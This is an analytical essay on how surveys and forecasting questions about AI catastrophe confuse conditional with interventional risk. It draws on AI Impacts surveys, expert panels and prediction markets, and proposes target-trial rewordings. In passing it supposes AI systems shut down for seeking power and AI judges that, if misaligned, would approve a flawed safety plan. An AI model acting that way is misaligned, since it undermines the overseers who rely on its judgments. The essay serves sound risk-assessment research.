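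Using the conditional figure can change which cause looks more important. Making the institutions competent would reduce the risk to 8%, which removes 69% of it. A funder who used the conditional figure for solving alignment (73%) would conclude that it does more good than improving institutions, when in fact it does less (61%).

The conditional risk can also overstate the interventional risk. Suppose the table's rows describe a safe world and a dangerous one, and people solve alignment mainly after frightening accidents, which are more common in the dangerous world. If the 80% and the 20% swap places, the conditional risk becomes 13%, while the interventional risk stays at 10%.

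The conditional risk is the right figure for someone who has just heard the news and wants to know how worried to be. To estimate the interventional risk, a survey could ask separately about the risk under competent and incompetent institutions, then weight the answers by how likely each kind is today. The analyst in the heart transplant example adjusted for the patients' condition in the same way. The method works only if the survey designers think of everything that affects both alignment and catastrophe, and they would still have to define "solved".

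### Conditional forecasts in use

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives conditional forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, the experts estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If these were interventional risks, meaning the risks that would result from setting the pace of progress, slowing AI from rapid to slow progress would cut the risk by 80%.

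The institute claims only that such scenarios "partially" identify the additional risk from rapid progress, which seems right. Experts did say that faster progress increases risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. But a world with rapid progress probably also has more investment, fiercer competition and looser rules. A law that slowed AI down might not reduce the competition.

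By the same experts' estimates, AI accounts for 67% of all catastrophic risk in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one. The institute calculated these shares by dividing each expert's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the risk from all causes. The shares classify catastrophes by cause. They don't measure how much risk would disappear in a world without AI, where people might lack AI tools for stopping a pandemic. The experts also had trouble agreeing on how to classify the causes. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with every danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the other dangers as separate.

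An event can raise a forecast of catastrophe even if causing that event would lower the risk. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would be good indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. A prediction market, *Conditional on the following events*, reuses some of them, including whether anyone will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it sought power. News of a shutdown might make a forecaster more worried, because it would show that AI systems do seek power, even though the shutdown itself presumably makes the world safer.

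A reader of *AI risk microdynamics survey* noticed a related difficulty with a question about a test for misalignment. Building such a test would probably require far better tools for looking inside AI systems than we have today, and those tools would also help people align the systems. An aligned superintelligence might also invent the test within days. Worlds that have the test would therefore be safer than average even if nobody used it.

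### Questions that name a pathway

Most surveys don't ask about a change. Many ask about a pathway to catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI. Others ask only how likely a catastrophe is.

The best-known survey of AI researchers has had four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. Its general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction, or a disempowerment of humanity that is similarly permanent and severe. This names neither a pathway nor a change. A narrower version names a pathway by asking about the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports these results:

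| What causes the outcome | Year | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Any extinction caused by uncontrollable AI is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower version of the question should never get the higher figure, but it did in both years. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. However, the gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Respondents may have found extinction easier to imagine when the question described how it could happen.

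Dividing 19.4% by 16.2% to find the share due to loss of control gives 120%, which is impossible for a single pathway. *Thousands of AI Authors* warns that wording has large effects. It cites a study in which college graduates gave much lower estimates of existential risk from AI after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. Their estimates differed almost a million-fold between wordings.

Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. About 10% of the people invited responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers and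 those companies now publish less.

The question in a February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk was broader still. It covered extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 and did not mention AI. The median of 59 answers was 25%, but respondents disagreed about what they were estimating. One would not count a future in which humans deliberately gave power to a successor species that kept many human values.

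*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* covers pathways in more detail. In August 2020, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers who received it replied. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimated the probability of each of five scenarios. Three involved misaligned AI, and the others were war and deliberate misuse. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario, and 20% for "other scenarios". The median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%.

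This is another tally of causes, so it doesn't follow that solving alignment would remove half of the risk. The war category also relies on a counterfactual, since a war counts only if there would have been no catastrophe "without the developments in AI", but the survey doesn't describe the world without those developments.

A reader complained that one question combined the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. The reply was that humanity could have avoided either catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. That is true, but the decisions are opposites, so a funder who saw a high number for the combined category couldn't tell whether to promote AI or restrict it.

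### Questions that name a change

In May 2021, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Each question asked how likely it was that a particular cause would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first cause, a pathway to that outcome, was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended, and the median answer was 30%. The second was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the median was 20%.

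The instructions for the question about research describe the hypothetical change unusually well. Respondents had to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible, except for an enormous research effort. For example, ten thousand well-coordinated researchers, running as computer emulations, might work for what felt to them like 200 years, long before anyone built human-level AI. The instructions excluded a world where God hands humanity a perfect program.

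The respondents still imagined different versions. One gave 15%, assuming that the researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever was building the AI, who might ignore it. He thought research would make much more difference if the researchers built the AI themselves, and his answer would then be about 30%. Another pointed out that a civilisation willing to pause everything for this project must be willing to give up some competitiveness, and that this willingness might remove most of the risk. She was supposed to imagine changing only the research, but she drew conclusions about the kind of civilisation that would do it, which treats an intervention as a condition, as in the example about institutions.

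Some respondents had a more basic problem with the pathway question. One asked which worlds he was supposed to be comparing. Another answered 50% but said the figure would be closer to 15% on the most plausible narrow reading, because the wording might cover futures in which people never build advanced AI.

In the 2020 survey of scenarios, the median estimate of total AI risk was 10%, which is lower than either of the medians for a part of the risk. Dividing those medians by the total would be meaningless because the people and the definitions were different. A survey meant to produce an attributed share has to ask the same people about both the total risk and the part.

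AI Impacts also asks about a change, but not about its effect on risk. It asks researchers which global speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They are told to assume that any change in speed affects all projects equally, which excludes the one-sided pause that increased the danger in the 2013 race model. Portfolio reports that in the latest round, 34% chose a slower speed, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. If AI Impacts kept this wording but asked for two probabilities, one with a general slowdown and one without, it could estimate how much risk the slowdown would remove.

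A recent Delphi study, described in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, comes closer to doing that. In a Delphi study, experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of these a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if things go on as usual. The number falls to five with "pragmatic mitigations", according to *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks*.

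The drop from 18 to five is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much of the risk can be attributed to a given cause, because a risk that falls from 11% to 9% leaves the list while one that falls from 60% to 12% stays on it. A financial loss of $100 billion also counts as a catastrophe here, so we can learn little about extinction from the results. "Pragmatic" could cover anything from better testing to new laws.

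### When a question counts alignment as solved

Forecasting websites have an extra problem, because someone has to decide whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* has a median forecast of 1% from 212 people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people, and the "weak" kind meets a lower standard. The title alone doesn't define what would count as a solution, so a low forecast could reflect either pessimism or a demanding definition.

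One way around this is to ask about something easy to observe. In a 2023 question, NMorrison asks whether OpenAI will announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the main technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. The forecast from 215 people is again 1%. Anyone can check whether OpenAI made an announcement, but the announcement could be wrong, and another company could solve the problem first. *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) relies on expert opinion instead, and 25 forecasters expect about 30% of experts to consider the techniques of the time sufficient. This avoids a yes-or-no verdict, but readers still have to decide what percentage of experts would be enough to call alignment solved.

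The prediction market *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* has more detailed rules. It resolves one year after a Metaculus question establishes that AGI exists. The answer is yes if leading researchers and leading AIs say they have agreed on a clear plan to keep further AI development safe. The organiser intends to judge this mainly by asking three leading AI systems, with a prompt that mentions agreement among at least 90% of leading developers. If nobody has built AGI by 2050, the market is void. Traders put the chance of yes at 35%, though few people have traded.

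Applying these rules to some possible futures gives the following results:

| What happens | Likely resolution |
|---|---|
| Developers agree on a plan, and it works | Yes |
| Developers agree on a plan with a flaw that nobody has noticed | Yes |
| One company has a method that works, but its rivals reject it | No |
| AI systems turn out to be safe, but nobody agrees on why | No |
| Nobody builds AGI by 2050 | Void |

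The AI systems acting as judges might also be misaligned, which would give them a reason to approve a bad plan. The organiser has few better options, since no instrument measures whether alignment is solved. But the market measures agreement, and developers who can agree on a plan within a year of AGI are probably not racing very hard. If a forecaster treated the risk given a yes resolution as the risk "if alignment is solved", she would be attributing the benefits of cooperation to alignment.

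The worlds where alignment isn't solved are just as varied. In the market *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060*, one proposed reason for survival is that people never "solve" alignment but reduce the danger enough to avoid an existential catastrophe. The risk "if alignment isn't solved" is an average over worlds like this and worlds where everything goes wrong.

### Rewriting a question as a trial

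Hernán and Robins advise researchers who can't run an experiment to describe the one they would run, called the target trial, and then use existing data to imitate it. Forecasters have no data from the future, but describing the target trial still shows what a question leaves out. The table applies this approach to AI Impacts' question about inability to control AI.

| Part of the trial | Original question | Rewritten question |
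|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Nobody | The American and Chinese governments |
| What changes | Nothing | They forbid developers to use a new model above a stated size until inspectors have tried for six months to make it resist correction, and failed |
| From when | No date | 1 January 2028 |
| Compared with what | Nothing | Neither government adopts such a rule before 2051 |
| Outcome | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, through inability to control AI | More than 10% of the world's people die within five years, from any cause |
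| By which date | No date | 31 December 2050 |

Respondents now give two probabilities, one with the rule and one without. They should also imagine that a coin toss decides whether the governments adopt the rule. Otherwise they might reason that two governments able to agree on inspections must be on good terms, and give the risk conditional on adoption.

The rewritten outcome includes deaths from any cause, including the rule itself, so nobody has to judge whether a particular disaster happened because people couldn't control AI. A disaster that would happen with or without the rule adds the same amount to both probabilities, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

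Suppose a forecaster answers 8% with the rule and 12% without it. The rule would remove a third of the risk in a world that otherwise wouldn't have the rule. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that the rule will be adopted anyway, and that it would work equally well in that case, her estimate of the actual risk is 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 12%, or 11%. The attributed share is then (11 − 8) ÷ 11, or 27%.

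The rewritten question is narrower than the original. The 27% applies to one rule, adopted by two governments on one date, so someone hoping for a breakthrough in alignment research learns almost nothing from it. A share for "misalignment" would have interested more people, if it had a definite meaning. The new outcome also leaves out a future that the original question included, in which AI systems take power permanently without killing many people. The new question is still somewhat vague, since the result may depend on how skilled the inspectors are.

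The new question will also go out of date. If the governments do nothing in 2028, nobody can sensibly ask it in 2030, whereas AI Impacts can repeat its old wording every year and see whether researchers are becoming more worried. Only one of the forecaster's two probabilities can be tested, because the governments will either adopt the rule or not.
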